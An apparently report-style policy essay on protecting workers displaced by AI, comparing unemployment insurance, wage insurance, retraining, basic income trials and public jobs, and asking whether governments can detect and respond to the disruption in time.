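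Suppose a 52-year-old who earned $50,000 a year loses her job. The table shows what she would receive in total over the next two years if unemployment benefits replace half of her pay. (Many states pay less.)

| Support | She takes a $35,000 job after three months | She never finds another job |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks | $6,250 | $12,500 |
| The same benefits, extended while she retrains | $6,250 | $50,000 |
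| Wage insurance, on the terms of a former US program | $10,000 | $0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Offer of a public job at $35,000 | $0 | Up to $70,000, for full-time work |

### Unemployment insurance

In the United States, unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, usually for up to 26 weeks while they look for another. It lets them pay the rent and hold out for a job that suits them. It also makes unemployment less painful, so some people look less hard for work.

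The effect of longer unemployment benefits on employment depends on how many jobs are available. If ten people apply for six jobs and one stops looking because her benefits last longer, someone else takes the job she would have had, and six people are still employed. If there are ten jobs, hers stays empty. Longer benefits should therefore reduce employment least in a deep recession, when jobs are scarce.

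A US program dating from 1970 automatically extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but it often starts late, so Congress has repeatedly passed additional emergency extensions. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic finding that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

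Congress went much further in the pandemic, adding $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits from March to July 2020 and $300 a week from December 2020 to September 2021. It also covered people who don't normally qualify. Someone who had earned $600 a week and qualified for $300 in ordinary benefits got $900 a week in the spring of 2020. Equitable Growth (2022), a left-leaning research group, judged that the expanded benefits raised spending about as effectively as the stimulus checks that went to most households. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, point to some evidence that the generous benefits slowed the recovery in employment. That evidence comes from states that ended the benefits ahead of schedule in 2021, when employers were hiring again, so it doesn't contradict the findings from periods when jobs were scarce.

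Many states run the system on old computers. During the pandemic, these states took months to set up emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

So far, AI seems to have harmed mainly young people whom employers never hired, and unemployment insurance usually pays them nothing because they have not lost a job. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new workers who have searched without success and for people whose benefits have run out. If unemployment stayed extremely high, benefits would continue under the proposal but gradually converge on the same amount for everyone, because it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier for years. The result would be close to a basic income for people without work.

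### Wage insurance

People who lose a good job often hold out for another that pays as well, and the longer they are out of work, the worse their offers tend to get. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference if they take a lower-paid job. Under the US version, workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition could claim half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

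The best evidence for wage insurance comes from a study of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above and just below the program's age cutoff of 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for that, the paper makes the same comparison among workers whose applications to the program the government had rejected, and subtracts that difference from the first.

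Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8–17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, or 26%, without counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner, and there was no sign that they ended up in worse-paid jobs. The government gained money overall, because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. However, a graph in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the study, shows a gain of only about $10,000 without the subtraction used in the $18,000 estimate.

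Canada tested a more generous version in the mid-1990s and got much less for its money. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) describes a randomized trial with 8,144 people, half of whom could claim 75% of their wage loss if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Six in ten of those offered the supplement didn't find one in time, and only two in ten ever received a payment. The offer raised full-time employment in the first six months by 4.4 percentage points, but 15 months after the trial began, average earnings were 4.6% lower than in the control group. The government saved almost nothing on unemployment benefits and lost about 1,340 Canadian dollars per person.

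The deadline probably explains part of the difference. More than 40% of the eligible American workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks to do so. The US program had the same deadline during its pilot phase, when few people used it.

Germany's program also had disappointing results, but they are weaker evidence about wage insurance itself. The program covered half of the wage loss in the first year and 30% in the second, and workers had to apply before they started the new job. Few applied, even after researchers sent out information about the program. According to Hyman and colleagues, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether it helped.

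A national wage insurance program might work less well than the American one, which covered so few people (fewer than 0.3% of those making new unemployment claims) that employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers might offer less. If the insurance pays half the difference between the old and new wages, a worker who used to earn $50,000 gets $45,000 in total from a $40,000 job. If the employer cuts its offer to $36,000, she still gets $43,000, so the employer saves $4,000 and she loses only $2,000. Some people might also find work faster by taking jobs that other job seekers would have gotten.

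Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find a job. Voyer warns that a wage supplement has little chance of success where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Wage insurance also ends after two years, but a worker's loss of pay may last longer.

### Retraining and the US trade program

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ran from 1962 to 2022, is the closest American precedent for a program to help workers displaced by AI. Workers who lost their jobs because of imports could retrain at the government's expense and draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained. Wage insurance was a small part of the program.

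Few people used Trade Adjustment Assistance. In 2021 the program spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. Even after the Great Recession it served only around 200,000 people a year. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor to certify that foreign competition had caused the layoffs at their workplace, and the department has approved about 61% of petitions since the program began. Investigators could demand confidential company records but struggled to tell the effects of trade from those of automation. Workers who wanted longer unemployment benefits then had to enroll in training. An evaluation of the wage insurance pilot attributed the pilot's low use to the 26-week deadline, to workers not knowing about it, and to a rule that made them choose between wage insurance and training.

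Determining who qualifies would be even harder for a similar AI program, because layoffs are so hard to attribute to AI. Covering everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would cost more but avoid this problem.

Workers who did get in seem to have benefited for a while. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used the fact that investigators were assigned almost at random and some approved more petitions than others. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found signs in Virginia data that wage insurance and the program's training had similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance looks like better value, since the average recipient claimed only about $5,600.

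General retraining programs have a weaker record. A large randomized evaluation of federal job programs found that career counseling and job-search help raised earnings modestly, but paying for courses did not clearly raise them, at least in the first 30 months. Training also tends to bring smaller gains for older workers, who have fewer years left to use what they learn.

Programs that start from what employers need have done much better. In WorkAdvance, a US program for low-wage workers, training providers screened applicants, taught them skills for industries that were hiring, and helped them find and keep jobs. In randomized trials of WorkAdvance and similar programs, earnings rose by more than 10%, and in the best cases by more than 30%. These gains apply to applicants who passed the screening, so they may not extend to everyone who loses a job. Lee, Soroushian and colleagues add in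 *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* that the best programs are hard to expand and need expensive support services.

They also think employers' help will be limited. A company has a good reason to retrain a worker if its AI takes over 20–30% of the job, but much less reason if it takes over 70–80%.

Rapid progress in AI makes any training a riskier investment. Suppose a year-long course costs a worker $30,000 in lost pay and raises her later pay by $6,000 a year. She breaks even after five years in the new job. If AI takes over that job after three, she has lost $12,000.

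Retraining alone would not make up for a lasting fall in the demand for workers. If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, retraining them all changes who gets hired, but 40 still have no work. Training raises employment only where employers have vacancies they can't fill, as many hospitals do.

### Unconditional cash

A basic income is a regular cash payment with no conditions. A universal basic income goes to everybody, but most trials pay a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Recipients don't have to prove that AI took their jobs, and they keep the money when they find new ones. They may still work less because they can afford to.

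One of the largest American trials of regular cash payments, which Sam Altman helped fund, ran in Illinois and Texas from November 2020 to October 2023. It gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so $1,000 a month was equal to about 40% of the average income.

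*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to work and worked one to two hours a week less. Their households' other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar of payments, partly because partners also worked less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Unemployed recipients took slightly longer to find work, but the jobs they found were no better.

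*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that households receiving the transfers spent at least $300 more a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. Their savings rose a little, but so did their debt, so their net worth stayed about the same. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and access to food improved a lot at first, but the improvements didn't last. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

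This result will disappoint anyone who hoped that cash would lead to better jobs or lasting gains in health. But the cash worked reasonably well as income support, since families had more to spend and most people kept working.

Smaller American trials often look more favorable, but they are less reliable. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, count 122 basic income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Thirty assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in these 30 trials, but reduced it by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

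Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. With 150 people in each group and about half of them employed, chance can produce an employment gap of 11 percentage points in either direction. Researchers also lost track of 37% of participants on average, and people who have found a job may be more or less likely than others to answer a survey. The larger trials deserve more weight, although the biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its sample.

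A trial in Kenya comes closer to a universal and permanent income. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after about two years. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.) People did less farm work for wages and more work for themselves, so total working time didn't change. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%. Households consumed 5% more, mostly food, and reported less depression, but their spending on health didn't clearly change. Other villages received about as much money in a lump sum, which had similar effects on business.

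Finland tested a basic income on people who were already unemployed, which makes its trial especially relevant to displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 of them €560 a month whether or not they found work. *Results of the basic income experiment*, a summary by VATT, the Finnish research institute that evaluated the employment effects, reports that recipients worked six days more than the control group between November 2017 and October 2018. A change to the benefit rules in 2018 may have caused some of that difference, and there was no effect overall in the first year. Recipients also reported less depression and loneliness and greater life satisfaction than the control group.

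### From a trial to a national program

A trial can't show how a national basic income would affect prices, because too few people receive the money. A landlord has no reason to raise the rent if one tenant in the city gets an extra $1,000 a month, but if every tenant gets it and the city builds no new homes, rents may rise and landlords would collect part of the payment. Employers might also have to pay more for unpleasant work if people could afford to refuse it. In Kenya, where whole villages received money, wages for farm and construction work rose. The researchers didn't detect a rise in consumer prices, but their estimates weren't precise enough to rule one out.

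Participants also didn't fund these trials. In Kenya, the money came from outside and amounted to about 15% of what comparable villages spent, so local businesses gained customers. A national program has to tax the same economy that receives the money. Those taxes would reduce some people's spending and might discourage work, and the trials didn't test either effect.

People may also respond differently to a permanent income than to a temporary one. Someone who receives payments for three years has good reason to keep her job, because she will need it in the fourth. With a permanent income, she might study for longer or retire earlier, and her children might grow up with different ideas about work. Corinth and Mayhew add that the American trials all took place at least partly during the pandemic or soon afterward, when government aid or inflation was unusually high.

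Above all, participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, so the fact that a few stopped working is weak evidence about an economy in which many people can't find work. If AI had eliminated half the jobs in a city, a payment that made some people less eager to work might even help, by leaving more vacancies for those who wanted a job. But living on $1,000 a month alone is very different from receiving it on top of a wage, and none of these trials measured what happens when a whole community lives on such payments.

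Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of US output and more than half of federal spending apart from defense and interest. The net cost to taxpayers would be much lower, because an engineer who receives $12,000 a year and pays $12,000 more in tax, for example, neither gains nor loses money. But the government would still have to raise tax rates enough to collect the full amount.

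Cash targeted at displaced workers would cost far less than a general payment. Paying $12,000 a year to the 15 million workers whom Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace would cost $180 billion a year, even if none of them found another job. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* argues that cash helps most at moments of disruption, such as losing a job. The group campaigns for guaranteed income, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Finnish results fit its argument better than they fit the case for a general payment. Targeting would again require deciding who qualifies, though an ordinary record of losing a job would be enough if eligibility didn't depend on the cause.

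### Protecting jobs or protecting income

Some economists and policymakers want to keep people in work, while others think it is enough to protect their income. The argument for protecting income is strongest when employing a person to do the job has become very wasteful. If AI can do a $50,000 job for $5,000, the employer could automate it, pay the worker $40,000 to stay at home and still save $5,000. The worker would lose $10,000 a year but gain all of her working time. No employer would do this voluntarily, but a government could achieve something similar with taxes and payments.

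Whether she would accept depends on what she gets from her job besides pay. Anthropic writes that there is dignity in work and wants society to keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. In focus groups during the Canadian trial, people described losing their jobs as personally as well as financially devastating, and linked returning to work with their self-esteem. Hyman and colleagues cite studies that connect job loss with higher mortality and worse schooling for the worker's children.

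These workers lost their pay and their work at the same time, so it's hard to tell which loss harmed them. They also lost their jobs while most people around them kept theirs. Being out of work might feel less shameful if it were common, though it could also be worse if whole towns lost their daily routine. The Finnish trial suggests that losing income causes part of the harm, because recipients felt better even though they were barely more likely to find work.

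Workers can also go on strike, which gives them some of the leverage over governments that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

Measures that protect jobs can hinder adjustment if demand for workers falls permanently. They leave out anyone who isn't employed, and they can keep unproductive companies in business. Anthropic supports tax credits for companies that retain workers and move them into new roles, but it warns that such measures could make it harder to adjust to a lasting change by keeping income tied to employment. It expects to phase some of them out if demand does fall permanently.

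### Public jobs in care and education

A government can also create jobs itself. For its most severe scenario, Anthropic wants the government to spend much more on jobs that involve working with people, such as teaching and health care, where the United States already has persistent staff shortages. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would have the government pay higher benefits to people who move into fields such as child care, elder care and public safety. Representative Casar's token tax would help pay for such jobs, and Lee and colleagues include subsidized jobs among their options.

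Each public job costs far more than a basic income, but the public gets something in return. If a job pays $45,000 and needs another $10,000 for supervision and equipment, a million of them cost $55 billion a year. If the care that each person provides is worth $40,000 to the families who receive it, the net cost falls to $15 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

Subsidized jobs help only if they wouldn't have existed otherwise. If a school that was about to hire ten assistants with its own money hires ten subsidized ones instead, employment doesn't rise. Pay is also difficult to set, because high wages would draw staff away from private nursing homes and low ones would attract few applicants. Looking after a frail person takes skill and patience, which a laid-off programmer may lack, so a program that gave care jobs to anyone who needed work could harm the people receiving care.

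Unlike wage insurance or retraining, public jobs don't require private employers to want more workers, so they could survive a permanent fall in the demand for labor as long as voters were willing to pay for them. They would be easy to justify while children and patients did better with human help. If machines could teach and nurse just as well for much less money, the government would be paying people mainly so that they have jobs, and some of them might prefer the money and the free time.

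## Whether governments can act in time

Wage insurance, training and public jobs help a displaced worker only if they exist when she needs them. A government has to detect the disruption, decide on a response, deliver it to the right people, and withdraw or change it when conditions change. The delays add up. Suppose AI costs 100,000 bookkeepers their jobs. If official figures reveal the losses after nine months, the legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, and agencies need six months to set up the program, the first payment arrives almost three years late. By then many of the bookkeepers will have taken worse jobs or stopped looking. (The numbers are invented.)

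### Two plans

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework of June 2026 is meant to save time by settling the responses in advance. Brookings describes it as the first such plan from a leading AI developer. It ties each group of measures to a level of US unemployment.

| Situation | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economy, but workers' skills lose value quickly | About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier occupational licensing |
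| Disruption on the scale of a recession | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have no benefits, aid for hard-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Disruption without precedent | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, public jobs in care and education, new taxes, perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund |

The most surprising proposal on Anthropic's list, given that it sells AI, is to control how fast firms displace workers. It would support regulations and incentives to do this at around 10% unemployment, provided they apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the layoff trap leads to the same conclusion. But Anthropic doesn't say what the rules would be, and they would come very late, when it could already have sold a lot of AI. The United States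 had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, and a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more.

The highest threshold is also vague, because Anthropic doesn't say which peak in unemployment it means. US unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982, 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment is nearly 12% in the company's own extreme scenario for 2030, which exceeds the 1982 peak but not the other two. An economy in which labor's share of income had fallen from 60% to 45% might therefore still qualify only for the measures meant for a recession.

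Brookings groups policies by what they do. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence which jobs workers train for and how employers use AI, "buffers" soften the loss of income, and "shifts" change the role of work itself, for example through a shorter working week. Most of Anthropic's measures are buffers. Brookings gives more attention than Anthropic does to workers' bargaining power, noting that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union and that the jobs most exposed to AI are among the least unionized. It also recommends separate plans for regions, because past industrial decline did most of its damage in a few places. But it sets no thresholds for when governments should start using these policies.

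### Detecting the disruption

Anthropic's main trigger, the unemployment rate, showed no sign of trouble in November 2026. It was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). That is below even the level Anthropic uses for an ordinary economy. Yet *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a workforce group, which found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

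Even if each of those 1.5 million missing jobs had meant one more unemployed person, the rate would have been only about 4.9%. The trigger is too coarse to detect a serious problem in one part of the labor market. It also can't distinguish a little disruption from none. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, finds that modest change would raise unemployment by a tenth of a point, no more than it usually moves from month to month.

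The unemployment rate can fall as the job market gets worse, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If 96 people have jobs and four are looking, the rate is 4%. If one of the four gives up, it drops to about 3%, though nobody has found work. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes two scenarios for 2030. In one, the unemployment rate also fails to show the harm to workers. Contract work, unstable incomes and jobs with too few hours spread, but the rate doesn't change, so it never prompts a response. In the other, job losses arrive much faster than tax and benefit systems can cope with.

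Anthropic does recommend watching other signals, namely labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. They would have given a mixed picture:

- **Wages** looked bad. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But the official measure that includes benefits was still ahead of inflation in the third quarter.
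- **The labor share** was at its lowest since 1947. It has been falling since about 2001, so a record low is weak evidence about AI.
- **Underemployment** was improving when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) came out in September. The number of people who had part-time work but wanted full-time work fell by 414,000 in August, to 4.4 million.
- **Participation** was 61.8% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), about 0.3 percentage points lower than in January. An aging population pushes it down too.

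Some of the most alarming figures were misleading. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by a million in a year, but Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising earlier months. Its experimental corrected series shows growth of 337,000. The share of unemployed people who had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks reached 28%, the highest since 2021, but Berger attributes this to a fall in short-term unemployment, which is good news. If 1.93 million people had been looking that long in both years, their share would still have risen from 25% to 28% because total unemployment fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

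Hiring data for particular occupations would have given the clearest warning. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 a year earlier. Those counts vary widely from month to month, but it matters that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, not just technology firms.

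A government could use white-collar hiring as a trigger, but it would have to choose a baseline. The 1.5 million estimate extends the trend of 2005–2019. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extends the faster growth of 2015–2019 and gets twice as many. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of either estimate. A sensible compromise would be to start cheap measures, such as help with job searches, on a weak signal like this one, and expensive measures only when several indicators agree.

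### Deciding on a response

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that legislation moves much more slowly than AI. He writes that in about four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He thinks even the governments now paying attention are at least a year behind.

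Amodei also gives two reasons why acting early can go wrong. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. And a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, when they would be easiest to manage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic therefore asked mainly for transparency and better data, which would make it easier to write good laws later. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. For jobs he proposes gentler measures, such as better statistics, wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff, with long-term income support if demand for labor falls permanently. He says society should readily accept the inefficiency these policies cause, because AI's productivity gains are likely to make up for it.

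The pandemic is the best counterexample to his account of Congress. In March 2020, Congress passed an enormous relief law, including the extra unemployment benefits, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The crisis and its cause were clear. AI is more likely to displace people gradually, and legislators may be slow to act because they aren't sure whether AI, interest rates or earlier overhiring is causing the job losses.

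Automatic triggers avoid the wait for a vote. Senator Ron Wyden's October bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The bill would work well in a sudden recession, but it would have done nothing for the graduates who couldn't find office jobs in 2026, because unemployment was falling and most of them wouldn't have qualified for benefits anyway.

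In *AI & Jobs*, a commentary on the politics of AI, Leicht worries more about hasty policy than about delay. He argues that public concern about AI and jobs has grown faster than the supply of workable ideas. He considers a proposal workable if a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow, and he thinks basic income, free computing power and barriers to AI adoption all fail that test. Politicians who need something to announce may then present policies they already wanted, such as tariffs or the breakup of technology companies, as responses to AI.

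His argument is now partly out of date. By late 2026 Congress had plenty of bills, some of them quite detailed. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), for instance, would use money from the AI industry to pay for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. But Congress has had more trouble passing such bills than drafting them.

### What legislatures have enacted

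Most of the American laws on AI and work come from the states, and most protect particular professions. Brookings lists these examples:

- In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
- California defined community college faculty as human.
- Oregon stopped companies from advertising AI products with titles reserved for nurses.
- California passed a law in 2024 that requires human judgment when algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. States with quite different politics have since passed versions of it.

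Several of these laws aim mainly to protect patients and consumers, and any jobs they save are a side effect.

Other laws require employers to report on AI's effects on jobs. Three states now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella. In June 2026, New York's legislature approved a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The governor had still not signed it in late August, when its sponsors and unions held an event to press for the signature, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The governor had also set up a commission on AI and the state's workers.

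At the federal level, none of the main proposals on AI and jobs had been adopted. Even the least controversial, collecting better statistics, had got no further than a bipartisan push by two senators, which Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) covered in July.

The state laws may help officials detect the disruption, and they protect some teachers and therapists, but they do nothing for a bookkeeper who loses her job to AI. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a right to retraining, which would come closer to helping her.

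### Delivering help: the China shock and the end of German coal

The surge of Chinese imports after 2000 is the best-studied recent case of displacement in the United States. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Brendan Price estimated that it eliminated 2.0–2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Some other economists think that new service jobs made up for the losses nationally, but those jobs were mostly in different areas from the lost ones. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared areas that made the same goods as Chinese factories with areas that didn't, and found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, although the surge had leveled off around 2010.

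The national unemployment rate would have been a useless trigger then too. It was about 4.5% in early 2007, even though many furniture and textile towns had been losing factories for years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's best-known study of the local damage appeared in 2013, more than a decade after China joined the World Trade Organization.

The United States had set up Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers displaced by trade in 1962, long before the surge in competition from China, but few people used it. In the areas most exposed to that competition, spending on disability benefits and medical care rose far more than spending on the program. Many people who might have retrained left the workforce instead.

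Germany ended hard coal mining much more carefully. In 2007, when the industry employed about 33,000 people, the federal government, two coal-mining states, the mining company and the union agreed to stop subsidized mining by 2018. Older miners, including underground workers from the age of 50, could leave early and receive payments until their pensions began. Younger ones retrained or transferred to other work. The last mine closed on schedule in December 2018, and the company had made no compulsory layoffs.

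That took 11 years and a lot of money, and it was only the final stage. West Germany had about 600,000 hard coal miners in the late 1950s, and over the following decades governments spent well over €100 billion on subsidies that slowed the industry's decline. In the Ruhr, the largest mining region, they also built universities, starting with Bochum's in the 1960s, and turned old industrial sites into parks, offices and museums. The miners did well, but the benefits to their towns were smaller. In Gelsenkirchen, once a major mining city, unemployment is still more than twice the national rate.

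The comparison suggests that a slow, generous transition with a fixed timetable can protect the workers already in an industry, even if it doesn't revive their towns. Such a transition would be hard to copy for AI, because Germany had one main employer, a strong union and a few well-defined places to plan for, and the government set the pace because it paid the subsidies. No government has that kind of control over when thousands of companies replace their bookkeepers with AI.

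Even a generous plan has to reach people through existing offices. Anthropic wants states to replace the old computer systems that failed in the pandemic so they can process claims faster and catch fraud across state lines. Brookings is just as worried about training, which it says receives little public money in the United States and responds slowly to employers' needs. These improvements would be useful in any recession, whatever AI's effects. Many other countries have much less in place, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

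### Withdrawing or changing the response

Anthropic's plan would drop some of its early measures if the demand for labor fell permanently, so it depends on recognizing that a fall is permanent. But no statistic can distinguish a lasting fall from a temporary shock while it is happening. A bookkeeper who has been out of work for a year looks the same in the data whether her occupation is about to recover or disappear.

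Governments often end programs for reasons that have little to do with need. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped taking new applicants in 2022 because Congress let its authority expire, though people were still losing jobs to imports. German coal subsidies, by contrast, lasted for decades after the industry had become uncompetitive. A 2007 agreement ended them by reducing payments each year and setting a closing date.

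An automatic trigger can also switch a program off at the wrong time. If benefits end when unemployment falls below 5%, they may stop because people have given up looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. A better rule would also require the share of adults with jobs to recover, since that share doesn't rise when people stop looking.

### Planning without a reliable forecast

Forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. Britain's Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 but published them only in 2025. AI had changed so much in the meantime that the office replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030*. Forecasts of mass unemployment have fared badly too. *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed*, a skeptical commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the predicted collapse in white-collar work has repeatedly failed to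 appear, and describes only slow disruption at the margins of the job market.

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) looks for policies that work reasonably well whichever forecast is right. Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, where machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, where machines get better at tasks they already do. Sytsma simulated 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds of automation in thousands of possible futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how strongly tasks depended on one another.

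One of the report's yardsticks is regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same future. A simple case with invented growth rates shows how it works:

| | Growth if AI spreads slowly | Growth if AI spreads fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 4% | 1 point |
| Policy B | 3% | 3.5% | 0.5 points |

Policy A is better for someone who is sure that AI will spread fast, but Policy B is safer for everyone else because its results are never far from the best. If the goal is growth of at least 2.5%, B reaches it in both futures, while A reaches it in only one. The report defines robustness as the probability of reaching a goal across all the simulated futures.

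Strong incentives for vertical automation were part of every top-performing combination, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. No single approach to horizontal automation did as well. Whether to encourage it or hold it back depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread by itself, and nobody can forecast either. Many combinations allowed moderate growth, but very rapid growth required particular policies and favorable technology, even for a government willing to accept more inequality.

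Sytsma suggests that governments strongly encourage vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation, especially if they want to maintain growth while managing inequality. The advice is hard to apply because a single AI upgrade at a call center may do both, improving the existing software and replacing ten more people. Sytsma acknowledges that researchers still need to develop ways to tell the two apart within a company or industry. Testing thousands of futures also protects only against wrong numbers, because every simulation shares the mistake if the model itself leaves out something important.

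*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides experts into the patient, who expect change to take decades; the excited, who expect AI to create more opportunities than it destroys; and the alarmed, who expect large and rapid harm. It argues that governments can start acting without knowing which group is right. This argument is convincing for cheap measures with other uses, such as better labor statistics and faster benefit payments. It is much less convincing for rules on the pace of automation or a permanent income for everyone, which would be expensive mistakes if the patient or the excited turned out to be right.

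### Leaving it to the market, or to other countries

Hayek's point about information suggests that markets may adapt better than agencies can plan. An official in Washington doesn't know which accounting firms will need more staff next year, but the firms have some idea. The labor market in late 2026 gives this view some support. Berger thinks it was slowly improving, and one economist Rainey quotes thought the country was at or very near full employment. But the China shock shows that markets can adjust so slowly that people in the wrong place take a very long time to find new work, and some never did.

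Foreign competition limits what any one government can do to slow automation. Leicht expects economies that restrict AI heavily to fall behind. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), another RAND report, estimates that giving up autonomous AI agents through 2045 would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, worth 1.2–2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 6–14% of current GDP a year. Few governments would accept such a loss while their rivals went ahead. But a delay of a year or two would cost far less than giving the technology up, and some work, such as teaching and nursing, can't easily move abroad.

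The objection also applies mainly to policies that slow the adoption of AI. Denmark, whose system Brookings recommends as a model, makes it fairly easy for companies to dismiss people, pays generous unemployment benefits and helps people into new jobs. A country that copied it could let companies adopt AI as fast as they liked, and workers might resist less if losing a job did them less harm.
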